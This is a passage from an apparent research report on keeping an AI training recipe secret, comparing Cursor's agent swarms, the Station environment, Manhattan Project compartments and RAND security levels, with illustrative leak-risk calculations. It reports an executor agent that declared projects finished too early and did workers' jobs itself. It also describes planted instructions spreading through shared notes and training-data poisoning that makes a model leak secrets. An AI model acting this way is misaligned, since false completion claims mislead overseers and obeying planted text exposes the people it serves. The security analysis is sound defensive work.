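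Cursor next separated the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and they could start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker finished one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Lin says this let the system grow without any agent getting tunnel vision. In the best-known test, the agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, Goldman (2026) reports that chief executive Michael Truell wrote that the browser "kind of works." She also lists data leaks among the worries about using such systems in business.

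Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026) describes the steps between these designs. In one version, a planner wrote out the whole approach, an executor carried it out with the help of workers, and the judge decided whether to run another cycle. The slowest worker held up each cycle, and the plan could not change until the next one. Cursor therefore dropped the separate planner and had a single executor plan and manage continuously. It also dropped the judge. The executor began to sleep at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project finished too early. Lin concluded that it had too many roles at once, including research, planning, checking on workers, reviewing code and merging.

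Cursor also tried a dedicated integrator, which checked quality across the whole project and merged the workers' changes. Changes from hundreds of workers had to go through this one agent, and it became a bottleneck. Cursor removed it because the workers could handle conflicts themselves. This would only partly help a laboratory that wants to limit what any one agent knows. No single agent had to read every change any more, but any agent could still find the combined result in the project's shared files.

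### What the successor can read

In the design Cursor settled on in February, a root planner is responsible for the user's entire request. It writes tasks but no code, and it doesn't know which agents pick the tasks up. When a planner decides that part of its job is large enough, it starts a sub-planner to take over that part completely, and the sub-planner can do the same. Each worker gets its own copy of the repository, the project's full set of files. It talks to no other agent, and when it finishes, it writes a single handoff, which the system delivers to the planner that requested the task.

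Lin wants the handoff to include concerns, findings and any departures from the plan as well as the result. This is good practice in software, but in a laboratory, a worker testing learning rates might add that it had to halve the batch size because the runs kept crashing. The planner would then learn two parts of the recipe after asking for one. Handoffs travel up to planners with "increasingly global views," in Lin's phrase, so the root's held share would grow as the project went on.

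In January, Lin wrote that the system still needed periodic fresh starts. The February design relies less on replacing planners. A planner that seems to have finished still receives late handoffs, reads the latest files and can plan again. To keep agents from drifting, Cursor had them rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, summarize their work when they neared the context limit, and question their assumptions. The root planner is therefore more like one long-running planner that keeps condensing its memory than a series of short-lived ones.

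Whether Cursor replaces a planner or condenses its memory, the planner that continues the work can consult the whole repository. Lin says that new agents could still understand the browser's code and make progress on it. They could not have read all of it at once, because a million lines at roughly ten tokens each is about ten million tokens, ten times what even a million-token context can hold. A recipe is much shorter. The 12 settings in our example would fit on one page, so a new planner could read them all before doing anything else.

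The same is true of the workers. They are unaware of the larger system but have a complete copy of it, so each could reach all 12 parts of a recipe, like the workers with a shared folder in the earlier example.

Cursor also logged every agent's messages, actions and command outputs, with timestamps, so that staff could replay sessions. A shut-down instance remembers nothing, unlike an employee who rotates out of a job, but its logs remain. Rotating the integrator would therefore have to include restricting access to old logs.

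### Design documents and the Field Guide

In July 2026, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* described a new version of the system and the problems that compartments had caused in the old one. Two planners that didn't know about each other would build the same thing in different ways, and planners that did sometimes kept undoing each other's changes.

Cursor responded by having its agents share more. Planners now make design decisions themselves and must ensure that no two branches of the project decide the same question. Agents record their decisions in shared design documents, and any code that depends on a decision references the document. The compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, checks these references. If two documents conflict, a reconciler merges them, and the references carry the outcome to the affected code.

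Cursor also brought back the integrator in a narrower role. When two workers' changes conflict, a neutral agent merges them. Lin says the workers were bad at resolving conflicts themselves and tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own, although in January he had thought they could do it.

A laboratory could also use a neutral agent. An instance that settled a conflict between a learning rate and a layer design would need only 2 of the 12 parts. The laboratory would have to keep it from opening the other files, and could shut it down afterwards. However, recipes are harder to merge than software, because a compiler and some tests can quickly show whether two pieces of code fit together, while checking a learning rate against a layer design may take a training run. The result may also depend on a third setting.

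The *Field Guide* would be much harder to reconcile with secrecy. It is a folder that the agents maintain for one another, and the system puts its index into every agent's context at the start. Its only limit is on the number of lines. Lin reasons that because a model's weights don't change during the project, agents should write down whatever surprised them to save their successors time. In training research, surprises such as a text filter that worked much better than expected are likely to be the most valuable part of the recipe. The guide would give these discoveries to every new worker, including those that read web pages written by strangers.

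Cursor is also working on better handovers, and in March 2026 it reported that it had made self-summarization part of the training of Composer, its own coding model. Lin suggests training models to write for their successors by rewarding notes that help. If this worked, rotation would be easier and each handover would pass on more of the recipe.

Cursor compared the two versions by asking each to rebuild the database engine SQLite from its 835-page manual, without the original code or internet access. After four hours, the new version passed 73% to 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11% to 77%. With the model Grok 4.5, the old version split the project into 54 packages, three of them separate attempts at the SQL component, and ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it. The new version had 9 packages and fewer than 1,000 conflicts.

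Cursor ran these tests itself, and it changed so many things between versions that nobody can say how much the shared documents contributed. Still, a laboratory that kept its planners from seeing one another's decisions should expect duplication like that of the three SQL packages.

Review agents may need less shared context, as Cognition's experience with its code reviewer also suggested. Cursor tried giving them a worker's full transcript, only its output, or only the codebase. They didn't catch every error with any one of these, and a combination worked best.

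### Agents that help train Cursor's model

Cursor also uses agents to develop its own models, which is close to the recipe research this report is about. Lee Robinson (2026) says in a conference talk, *Recursive Model Improvement*, that every member of the machine-learning team has a fleet of agents and can train models from the messaging service Slack. One team is working on automating how research runs are launched, reviewed and monitored. Some researchers leave their agents to generate difficult training problems or build new tests. If a run breaks, an agent can message or page the researcher, who might otherwise lose hours to an unnoticed fault.

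Cursor's agents therefore already do two parts of the twelve-part recipe. They create training problems for reinforcement learning, and Lin says the swarm has generated billions of tokens of synthetic training data. Smaller models derived from Composer help with a third part, scoring answers. In *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, Lin, Modi and colleagues report that Cursor's agents also spent three weeks optimizing 235 of the small programs that run on Nvidia's chips. Such improvements make training cheaper, so a competitor would want them too.

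Robinson wants agents to work with the company's Slack discussions, documents and system logs as well as its code, because this context makes them more capable. An agent with all that access has a very large reachable share, and so would any replacement. The fleets may not use Lin's planners, so the talk is weak evidence about rotation in training research, but it does show that the company's incentives favor telling agents more.

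### The chance of a leak with more integrators

Suppose that only the current integrator has the recipe, and that in any week there is the same small risk of a leak, λ. The chance of getting through a very short time dt without a leak is 1 − λdt. Multiplying these chances together over T weeks gives e^(−λT), so the chance of a leak is

1 − e^(−λT)

Now suppose k integrators take equal turns of T/k weeks. Each avoids a leak during its turn with probability e^(−λT/k), and all k do so with probability (e^(−λT/k))^k, which is again e^(−λT). For a risk of 1% a week over ten weeks, the chance of a leak is 9.5%, whether the laboratory uses one integrator or a hundred. Rotation makes no difference under these assumptions, because some instance always has the recipe.

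A handover can also bring a risk of its own. It creates another copy of the notes and another log, and someone may set the new instance's permissions wrongly. If every new integrator adds a fixed risk p, the chance of at least one leak among k integrators is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, this risk is 1% for one integrator and about 9.6% for ten. The combined risk is 10.4% for one and 18.2% for ten.

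Rotation does lower the chance of a leak if the risk grows with the time an instance has served. An integrator that has read many reports may have more planted instructions in its context, and a long-running agent may become less careful about its rules, much as Cursor's agents drifted from their tasks. Suppose k integrators serve equal turns over a total time T, and each one's weekly risk starts at zero and rises at a constant rate a. The accumulated risk is a(T/k)²/2 per turn and aT²/(2k) over all k turns, so ten integrators accumulate a tenth of the risk of one.

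| Integrators over ten weeks | Steady risk | Fixed risk for each new integrator | Both of these | Risk that grows during each turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 2.0% | 11.3% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 1.0% |

For the last column, I chose a so that one integrator has the same 9.5% risk as in the steady case.

All the percentages are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured how an instance's risk of leaking changes over time. The last column also assumes that a new instance starts uncompromised. If the old integrator copied a planted instruction into its notes, its successor would read the instruction when it started, in a document it had good reason to trust. Something like the Field Guide could pass the instruction to all the agents at once.

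### Handovers limited to one phase

In every column of that table, each successor has everything its predecessor had. A leak would reveal less only if the handover left some of it out.

Suppose the laboratory develops its 12-part recipe in four phases, first data, then architecture, training settings and post-training, and settles three parts in each. At the end of each phase, a thief has an independent 1% chance of copying the integrator's context. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9% in every row of the next table.

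| Arrangement | Parts held at the end of phases 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | Average parts per theft | Chance that a thief gets the whole recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One integrator throughout | 3 / 6 / 9 / 12 | 7.5 | 1% |
| Four integrators, full handovers | 3 / 6 / 9 / 12 | 7.5 | 1% |
| Four integrators, notes from the previous phase only | 3 / 6 / 6 / 6 | 5.25 | about 0.01% |
| Four integrators, no notes from earlier phases | 3 / 3 / 3 / 3 | 3 | 0.000001% |

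Replacing the integrator gains nothing if each new one gets a full handover. If new integrators get no notes from earlier phases, a thief has to succeed four times to get everything. If each one gets the notes from the phase before its own, two thefts are enough, at the ends of phases 2 and 4. Replacement helps only if the new integrator can't reach old notes, logs and files, and Cursor's shared repository doesn't prevent that.

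The third integrator still has to choose a learning rate that suits the layer design. If the laboratory sealed the model, as it did the library in the sofa example, the integrator could train and score it without reading the design. If the scores matched those in the earlier learning-rate example, it would find that the new layer does best at rate 2.

Cursor's model Composer 2.5 is a rough precedent for handing a model from one phase of training to the next. It started from Kimi K2.5, an open model that another company had already trained, so Cursor's team could do the later phases without having made the earlier choices. Robinson says Composer 2.5 has become the most popular model in Cursor, which suggests that a team can do a later phase well with a finished model and little else. But Cursor's team wants to train its next model from scratch so it can control the whole process.

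The wish for control is a serious objection to phase-limited handovers, because a sealed model has the same drawback as the sealed library when something inside it needs changing. In Robinson's account, the stages also depend on one another. Users' reactions to one model shape the tests and training problems for the next, and the earlier model helps score the later one's answers. A laboratory that works this way has no clear point at which to hand over. It could let the third integrator send a request back to the architecture team, but a useful request would have to describe what had gone wrong, which would reveal some of the recipe.

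### Terms of service in the Station

The Station, a research environment in which several agents choose their own projects, explicitly limits how long agents stay. The limits help simulate a scientific community and are not meant to keep information secret. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery*, tested the Station on questions from published AI papers, with the answers withheld and no web access.

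Each run begins with six agents and lasts 300 *ticks*, or rounds in which every agent acts once. An agent may leave after 90 ticks and must leave by 150, so each place has between two and four occupants in a run. When an agent leaves, the system replaces it with another that uses the same model. The newcomer can join its predecessor's *lineage*, a full handover that gives it the same name and all the private notes of every earlier member. For its first 20 ticks, the newcomer can't access the shared papers and discussions, but it can read its lineage's records.

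One agent also serves as Supervisor. The system gives this role to an agent using a GPT model once it has published a paper inside the Station, which ensures that it knows the research. The Supervisor can no longer run experiments or publish. It approves the other agents' proposals, requires them to stay on a project for at least 60 ticks and checks in with them regularly. It can read the papers, experiments and shared files, but it must not suggest research directions.

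| Role | How long it serves | What a successor starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor planner, January 2026 | one cycle | the repository |
| Cursor root planner, February 2026 | keeps working as handoffs arrive | the planner condenses its own context |
| Ordinary Station agent | at most 150 ticks | the lineage's private notes, then the shared papers after 20 ticks |
| Station Supervisor | well beyond the usual limit | no automatic right to the role, but possibly the lineage's notes |

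The Supervisor has the best overview of any working agent in the Station, and the rules encourage it to stay. Its age limit is much higher than other agents', and its instructions say it should usually remain, for continuity. Its descendants don't inherit the role. But each run has only one place for a GPT agent, so the next Supervisor would have to be the newcomer in that place, after it had published a paper. If the newcomer had joined the old Supervisor's lineage, it would already have the private record of every agent's project. A laboratory that wanted rotation to protect its secrets would have to give the agent with the overview a short term and keep its successors from inheriting its notes.

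The Station recovered 62.7% of the withheld findings on average, compared with 15.4% for Codex Multiagent-v2, which has a central root agent. The two systems also differed in their models and methods, so Du and Chung don't attribute the gap to the Station's lack of a central agent. The results are also weak evidence that successors carry on the work well, because the Station had already recovered 61.2% by tick 100, when few of the original agents could have left.

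Continuity seemed to matter. Without the Supervisor and the periodic self-reviews that Du and Chung added, recovery on one task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The biggest losses were among findings that required agents to build on earlier results, and frequently replacing agents would probably put those same findings at risk.

At the end of a run, a Consolidation Agent reads the Station's papers, notes, logs and results and writes a report of at least 8,000 words. It took no part in the research and does only this job, but it can read the entire record. Du and Chung use it three times per run to even out differences between reports, so three more contexts contain the combined findings.

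## The Manhattan Project: a few people who held the whole

A laboratory could also have people combine the parts of the work. The best-documented example is the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Tens of thousands of people worked on small parts of it, and a few put the parts together. The project was protecting a weapon design rather than a training recipe, and much of the evidence comes from official histories and participants.

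### Groves's rule

General Leslie Groves took charge of the project in September 1942. The civilian committees that ran the early research had already limited what each group knew, and the Army extended these limits to nearly everything. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, quotes Groves's later description of the rule, that each man should know everything he needed for his job "and nothing else." He called this "the very heart of security." He also thought it made people work faster, because the project existed to produce a weapon and not to satisfy anyone's scientific curiosity.

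The Army's regulations turned the rule into two tests. A person had to need the information for the job, and could have only as much as the job required. Employees worked in small groups and could not inspect or discuss other groups' work.

The Army treated paperwork and purchases the same way. It divided the blueprints of the production plants so that no one could tell from one share what the plant was for. It had suppliers make equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and it told plant managers to spread their orders for raw materials among several firms. The bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, bought its supplies through an office in Los Angeles. Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, explain that someone who knew what the laboratory was ordering, and how much, might have worked out what it was doing and how far it had got. Such a person could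 have pieced the orders together much as the observer in the ServiceNow tests did with web searches.

Officials told workers at one of the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a plausible but false story about what they were making. In the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*, a chemist who worked there recalls that staff had to call uranium "Tuballoy," under threat of prison.

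### Who could see across the sites

Los Alamos designed the bomb, Oak Ridge separated the rare form of uranium it needed, and Hanford, in Washington State, produced plutonium, the other explosive material. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago studied plutonium and the reactors that made it.

In June 1943, Groves agreed with Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the directors at Chicago and Los Alamos, on what the two laboratories could tell each other. Named people at each laboratory could discuss the chemistry, metallurgy and some of the nuclear properties of the materials, but not the design of weapons or production piles. Only three people at Los Alamos received estimates of when large amounts of uranium and plutonium would be ready.

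| Person | Could see | Normally could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | every site, its schedule and its problems | nothing, by rule |
| Oppenheimer | the whole bomb design, and the Oak Ridge plants from November 1943 | some of the work at other sites |
| Scientist at Los Alamos | the laboratory's problems and progress | the production plants, and some figures |
| Chicago scientist named in the agreement | Chicago's own research, and what Los Alamos reported about materials | the weapon design |
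| Most Oak Ridge workers | their own part of the site | what the plant was making |

The Nuclear Museum describes Groves as the only person who knew about the entire project, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission. He knew the project mainly as an executive and relied on scientific advisers for the physics. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, notes that Groves saw the scientists' contribution as crucial but as only one of many components. Integration was therefore split between Groves, who coordinated the sites, and Los Alamos, which combined the technical results.

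Groves told his own superiors little. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, he recalls seeing no reason to tell Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that the project was failing to develop the barrier, an essential part of one of the uranium plants. He added that nobody in Stimson's position should have let him go "freewheeling". Stimson and his colleagues briefed only seven leaders of Congress in 1944. In another interview, held by the Nuclear Museum, Groves says that as far as he knew, Harry Truman learned of the project only when he became President.

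A laboratory that confined its recipe to one integrator would have the same difficulty, since few people would know enough to notice its mistakes. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell caution from self-interest. British scientists who arrived in late 1942 found that the Americans used compartmentalization as an excuse for withholding information from an ally.

### Why Los Alamos got an exception

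In 1942, nine universities and institutes divided the early physics work on the bomb, and working in separate places seriously hampered them. When the project gathered the work at Los Alamos, many of the scientists it hoped to recruit had already experienced compartmentalization in other war research and opposed it at the new laboratory.

Their main argument was that nobody could say in advance who needed to know what. Physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers had to solve problems they could not foresee, and finish by the time the plants had made enough explosive material. A need-to-know rule works well when someone understands the job well enough to divide it, and in 1943 no one understood the bomb that well.

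Groves saw every additional person who knew the design as a risk, and he thought that scientists who learned about one another's work would be distracted from their own. The two sides compromised by allowing free discussion inside the laboratory and isolating it more strictly from the outside world. The Army put Los Alamos on a remote mesa, with a fence around the town and another around the laboratory. Staff could not travel far or see outside friends except for work or in a personal emergency, and from December 1943 censors read their mail. Oppenheimer was responsible for security policy, so officers would not control what scientists told one another.

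Scientific staff could attend a weekly Colloquium, and those who went regularly got a generally complete and accurate picture of the laboratory's work. Hawkins and colleagues concede that the Colloquium was the hardest channel to justify on technical grounds and apparently the greatest security hazard. The laboratory kept it mainly because it gave people a sense of common effort. Speakers avoided many matters of military value and sometimes left out the numbers.

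Visits by Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluids, show how openness could help the design. Most of the staff were nuclear physicists with little experience of fluids. Taylor explained that when a light material pushes a heavy one, the boundary between them is unstable. This mattered to the explosives experiments, the design of the bomb and the predictions of its effects. Under Groves's rule, someone would have had to guess which groups needed to hear it. The account is favorable, since David Hawkins, who wrote the wartime history in 1946, had helped administer the laboratory's security.

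### What the compartments cost

Information moved more freely within Los Alamos than between it and the project's other sites. In its first summer, the laboratory received such vague and contradictory estimates of when uranium and plutonium would arrive that its Governing Board, a committee of senior staff, said it could not schedule the work. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the Oak Ridge plants until November 1943. A committee that reviewed the laboratory in May 1943 found that the staff had learned of uranium hydride, a possible bomb material, "somewhat by accident."

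The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that without compartments, the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier, because the facts that would have shown how to produce enough uranium had been in different compartments. Nobody can test this claim, and Szilard was one of the policy's loudest critics. James Franck, another physicist on the project, said the Army officers had to be unrelenting, but that the policy had wasted talent and "precious time." Edward Condon, whom Oppenheimer had recruited as an administrator, left after about a month, partly because he found the security policy depressing.

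Some people inside Los Alamos also knew very little. Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below* describes young enlisted men who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months when Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to tell them what the work was for. They then began working nights and inventing better methods, and they finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times their earlier rate.

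Feynman credits the explanation for the improvement, but he had also just replaced a manager who was neglecting the group, and the men learned to run two or three problems at once. They plausibly found such shortcuts because they knew the goal, and the result resembles that of *AOrchestra*, where workers given only their instructions lacked useful clues. But we can't tell from one group under a new manager how much of the improvement came from the explanation.

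### Uranium in the next room

Feynman also describes a danger that compartmentalization created at Oak Ridge. Staff there were learning to purify uranium and kept measuring its composition wrongly, even with written instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting, despite the Army's objections. He saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution through the plant and asked whether they would handle purified uranium the same way. They said they would, and they didn't know it might explode until he asked about it.

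According to Feynman, the Army had considered the risk. It knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and reasoned that the plant would never have that much purified material. But neutrons, the particles that sustain the reaction, are much more effective when water slows them down, so a far smaller amount of uranium dissolved in water could release deadly radiation. Physicists at Los Alamos knew about this effect, and staff at Oak Ridge knew how they stored the solution, but nobody had put the two facts together.

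Oppenheimer sent Feynman to inspect the plant. Feynman found that Segrè had checked the boxes in one room but missed those on the other side of the wall. Each room could look safe by itself even when the two together were unsafe.

An Army colonel wanted Feynman to tell the staff only what to do. Feynman replied that they could not follow safety rules they did not understand, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant unless they were fully informed. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. Feynman explained the physics, and the engineers formed groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plants.

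The story depends on Feynman's memory, and he liked telling stories. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge From Nuclear Disaster* dates the trip to 1944 and places it at the Y-12 plant, but it is a later retelling, not independent confirmation. Hawkins and colleagues do confirm that slow neutrons are better at splitting this form of uranium, and they describe the barriers between Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. How close the plant came to an accident is much less certain.

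Agents could make the same mistake with a recipe. A worker told never to exceed a certain batch size, with no reason given, wouldn't know that a new layer design had made the limit too high.

### What the spies could see

The Soviet Union obtained information from several sites. The National Counterintelligence Center describes leaks from the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, which did early work on the bomb, and from the Metallurgical Laboratory, and says investigators stopped both during the war. It judges that the espionage at Los Alamos in late 1944 and early 1945 was the most useful to the Soviets. Investigators did not learn of it until after the war.

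Security staff carried out more than 1,500 leak investigations, and most of the leaks they found came from carelessness or ignorance, according to *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014). Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes a 1944 internal history in which officials still believed they had prevented any substantial loss.

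Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British mission, whose members worked in nearly every division. As a scientist he could attend the Colloquium, and he had the training to understand what he heard. At Los Alamos he learned a substantial part of the bomb's technical secrets, which he drove down to Santa Fe and passed to Soviet agents.

Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, separately gave the Soviets information about the implosion design, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear material. The United States never prosecuted him. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, worked in the laboratory's machine shops. He could pass on descriptions and sketches of the parts he saw, but he was not among the scientific staff who could attend the Colloquium.

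Compartmentalization at Los Alamos therefore limited what Greenglass could learn, while the open discussions were meant for people like Fuchs and Hall. Greenglass also knew less physics, so the rules explain only part of the difference.

The compromise with Groves depended on isolation, but the laboratory lifted its ban on travel and outside contacts in the autumn of 1944, before the worst losses of secrets. The timing may be a coincidence, since by then the bomb design was more advanced and more worth stealing. Still, free discussion inside a laboratory is much riskier once people can easily leave with what they have heard.

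Copies of the records could also end up in an office that nobody thought of as a target. After the war, Feynman needed a document from the Los Alamos library, which had a vault and armed guards. A colleague who decided which papers to declassify had grown tired of going there, so he kept a copy of every document in nine filing cabinets in his office. Feynman guessed that the combination was a mathematical constant and opened one cabinet with the digits of *e*. The other eight had the same combination. Like the citation agent in Anthropic's Research feature, the colleague had the entire record because of a job that looked clerical.

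### A smaller circle

If each person who knows the whole design has an independent 1% chance of passing it to a foreign agent, ten people would have a 9.6% chance of at least one leak, as with the ten successive integrators in the Cursor example. With 100 people, about the number of scientists in the first plan for Los Alamos, the chance would be 63%.

A foreign intelligence service would concentrate on the ten, since each one would be worth more effort. But their individual risk would have to rise from 1% to about 9.6% for the ten to be as dangerous as the hundred. These numbers are only illustrative, but a smaller circle seems to help unless it makes each member a much easier or more heavily pursued target.

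A small circle is also easier to guard. The Army gave Oppenheimer, Compton and two other leading scientists bodyguards, who traveled with them almost constantly. A counterintelligence officer suggested that Oppenheimer's guards also monitor him, because he had associated with Communists before the war.

That officer reported in June 1943 that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party, and listed training a possible replacement as one option. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance the next month, whatever the file contained, because he was "absolutely essential to the project." As far as anyone has shown, Groves was right about Oppenheimer's loyalty. But he had to weigh the bomb against the security rules because Oppenheimer had become so hard to replace.

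### Where people differ from instances

Groves could not copy Oppenheimer, but a laboratory that distrusts an AI agent can start another instance from the same weights, give it the notes and shut down the first. Hawkins wrote that the success of Los Alamos depended partly on skills that were inseparable from people's personalities. A stolen report would not have included those skills, but an orchestrator's context is all text, so a thief who copies it and has a capable model can continue from the same point.

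People also can't forget on command. When investigators identified the Berkeley suspects, the laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted some into jobs where it could watch them. The Army sent a former employee of the Metallurgical Laboratory, who had taken classified papers with him, to the Pacific to keep him from passing on what he knew. After an AI instance ends, only its logs and notes remain to be dealt with.

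Those logs can be far more complete than anything the Army had. The Army opened letters, followed suspects and installed listening devices, but still missed Fuchs's spying. A company can record every file an orchestrator opens and every message it sends, and search the record for a leak.

The arithmetic above also works less well for agents. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass each decided to pass on secrets, and one person's refusal of a Soviet approach did not make the next person more likely to accept. Instances of one model have the same weights and usually similar instructions, so a planted text that fools one will probably fool many. Ten integrators running on the same model could be almost as easy to compromise as one.

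## RAND's five security levels: human go-betweens for a training recipe

In RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a modern counterpart to Groves's need-to-know rule, in which an AI company could divide its training methods into compartments and have cleared staff pass answers between them. They had human researchers in mind, so applying their security levels to agents is an extrapolation.

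### How RAND arrived at the levels

The study covers three kinds of insight: methods used before and during training, methods applied afterward, and methods that make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. It excludes weights, raw datasets and public knowledge, unless a company has built that knowledge into a private implementation. In the twelve-part recipe, the filter that removes poor text would count as an insight, but the text it filters would not.

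Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. The experts rated how feasible each kind of attack was for weaker and stronger attackers, and how well various defenses would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find security levels that were too weak or too strict. They also searched the literature, interviewed eight experts and collected comments on a draft.

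Most of the experts worked in security. Four were security engineers, four were security leaders and three specialized in espionage through people, while only one listed AI research. The study is therefore a better guide to how secrets get out than to how researchers would cope with the restrictions. The workshop also took place before most of the growth in AI-led research. The text refers readers to an appendix for the full ratings, but that appendix covers compartments instead, so outsiders can't check how closely the experts agreed.

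The result is a list of 44 ways to steal an insight, in nine categories. RAND's earlier study of model weights listed 38 of them. Five of the six new ones need little or no hacking. They include drawing a researcher out in conversation, recruiting a former employee and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments from 2016 in which testers visited 46 companies and, in 91% of attempts, picked up sensitive information just by looking. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that a trigger later makes the model leak secrets.

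### Five attackers, five levels

Each security level corresponds to an attacker with a certain amount of money, time and skill.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | How the company separates its insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | no compartments, only basic security |
| 2 | one professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | teams share sensitive work only with those who need it |
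| 3 | ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | formal compartments with codewords, access lists and monitoring |
| 4 | 100 people with a year and up to $10 million | separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| 5 | 1,000 people with several years and up to $1 billion | separate buildings and staff |

The levels are cumulative, and each builds on the protection for model weights at the same level. For weights alone, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls and estimates that a company could put them in place in six to 12 months.

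Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartments because insights, unlike weights, are hard to gather in one place. Guarding only the largest secrets wouldn't work, because some of the most valuable are among the smallest. They give the example of the attention mechanism behind today's language models, which someone could have leaked in a phone call. A company that can't prevent every leak can use compartments to make sure each one reveals only part of what it knows.

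The experts agreed on this principle and on the first two levels. Levels 4 and 5 would involve travel bans, a ban on remote work and possibly living quarters on site, and the experts disagreed about whether the added security was worth the damage to research. Nobody has tested a laboratory at these levels against the attackers in the table, and RAND claims only that level 5 could "plausibly" stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

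### One question at six degrees of protection

The example of an invented company, FrontierOrg, shows how compartments would apply to a training recipe. Its Training Process team has a recipe that reaches a given capability with much less computing than competitors need. Dr. Chen, on the Data Curation team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data so her team can decide what data to prioritize next.

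| Level | What Dr. Chen receives | How she gets it | What an intruder on her side could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | the full recipe, with its settings and the analysis behind them | a colleague pastes it into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | the full recipe |
| 1 | the full recipe | she opens the other team's files, and the system logs her visit | the full recipe, from any employee's account |
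| 2 | a summary of how efficiency varies with the data | her manager asks the other team's lead, who decides what to share | her team's work and the summary |
| 3 | a sanitized summary | a cleared colleague writes it and sends it through a logged channel | her team's work and the summary |
| 4 | a sanitized summary with a hidden mark unique to her | two cleared people approve it, and a secure system re-encrypts it for her team | the same, but the company can trace a leaked copy |
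| 5 | a sanitized summary | two cleared researchers write it, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a portable drive | the same, but with no network connection to the other team |

The answer Dr. Chen gets changes most at level 2. It stays much the same at higher levels, which mostly make it harder for anyone on her side to get more.

Level 2 depends on a team lead's judgment, and level 3 replaces this informal practice with software. The Training Process compartment is renamed ALPINE and Dr. Chen's is renamed SUMMIT, so the names reveal nothing about the contents. ALPINE's owner authorizes the transfer, and the monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. Someone who tried to collect answers from many compartments would leave a trail of these alerts.

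At level 4, the operating system also marks any document Dr. Chen writes from the summary and restricts where she can send it. At level 5, she doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrative staff who can see its source and destination but not its technical content.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues claim that at level 4 an intruder with full control of SUMMIT's servers would learn "nothing about ALPINE." This claim is too strong, because SUMMIT still has the summary. One answer may reveal little, but an intruder could combine it with others, as in the earlier learning-rate example.

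The scenario also ends after one answer. ALPINE's researchers can describe only the data mixes they have tried. If Dr. Chen is considering a new mix, somebody has to describe it to them, and that mix could be her own team's most valuable secret. So a useful exchange may need go-betweens to carry information in both directions, revealing some of each team's secrets every time.

### Who puts the parts together

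At level 4, no insider should be able to get a complete set of insights. At level 5, staff in the most sensitive compartments may work in only one compartment, or in a "tightly related set." Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that this is especially hard in AI research, where people often need to combine insights from several areas. They advise organizing the work so that fewer people need to. They don't say who would choose the final recipe.

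Allowing one group into related compartments helps a little. The group could handle both architecture and training settings, but nobody in it could check whether these choices suited the data or the post-training.

One level 3 measure comes closer to an answer. The company's build system can assemble the sensitive parts only when a job needs them, then delete the assembled copy or restrict access to it. A training run could use all 12 settings this way without any person or agent reading them together. But someone still has to choose the settings and work out why a run failed.

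An integrator's normal work would also trigger one of Level 3's alerts, which goes off whenever someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments into one place. The laboratory could exempt the integrator, but that would switch off the alert for the account a thief would most want.

Other people could end up with a broad view without anyone choosing them for it. At level 3, a central log records what passes between compartments, which may include the full text of every summary. At level 4, a team watching for insider threats monitors the content of employees' messages. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list executives among those who know critical things, but don't place executives in any compartment. A company at level 5 would probably need someone who could see across all the compartments, as Groves did.

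### Duty rotation and coding assistants

At level 4, staff with powerful access must take vacations and rotate their duties. A stand-in may then notice irregularities that the usual person was hiding. Rotation also limits how long anyone works unsupervised, but it does not reduce what people know, since each stand-in learns the job too. Cursor gave its agents fresh starts for a different reason, to stop them from drifting off task.

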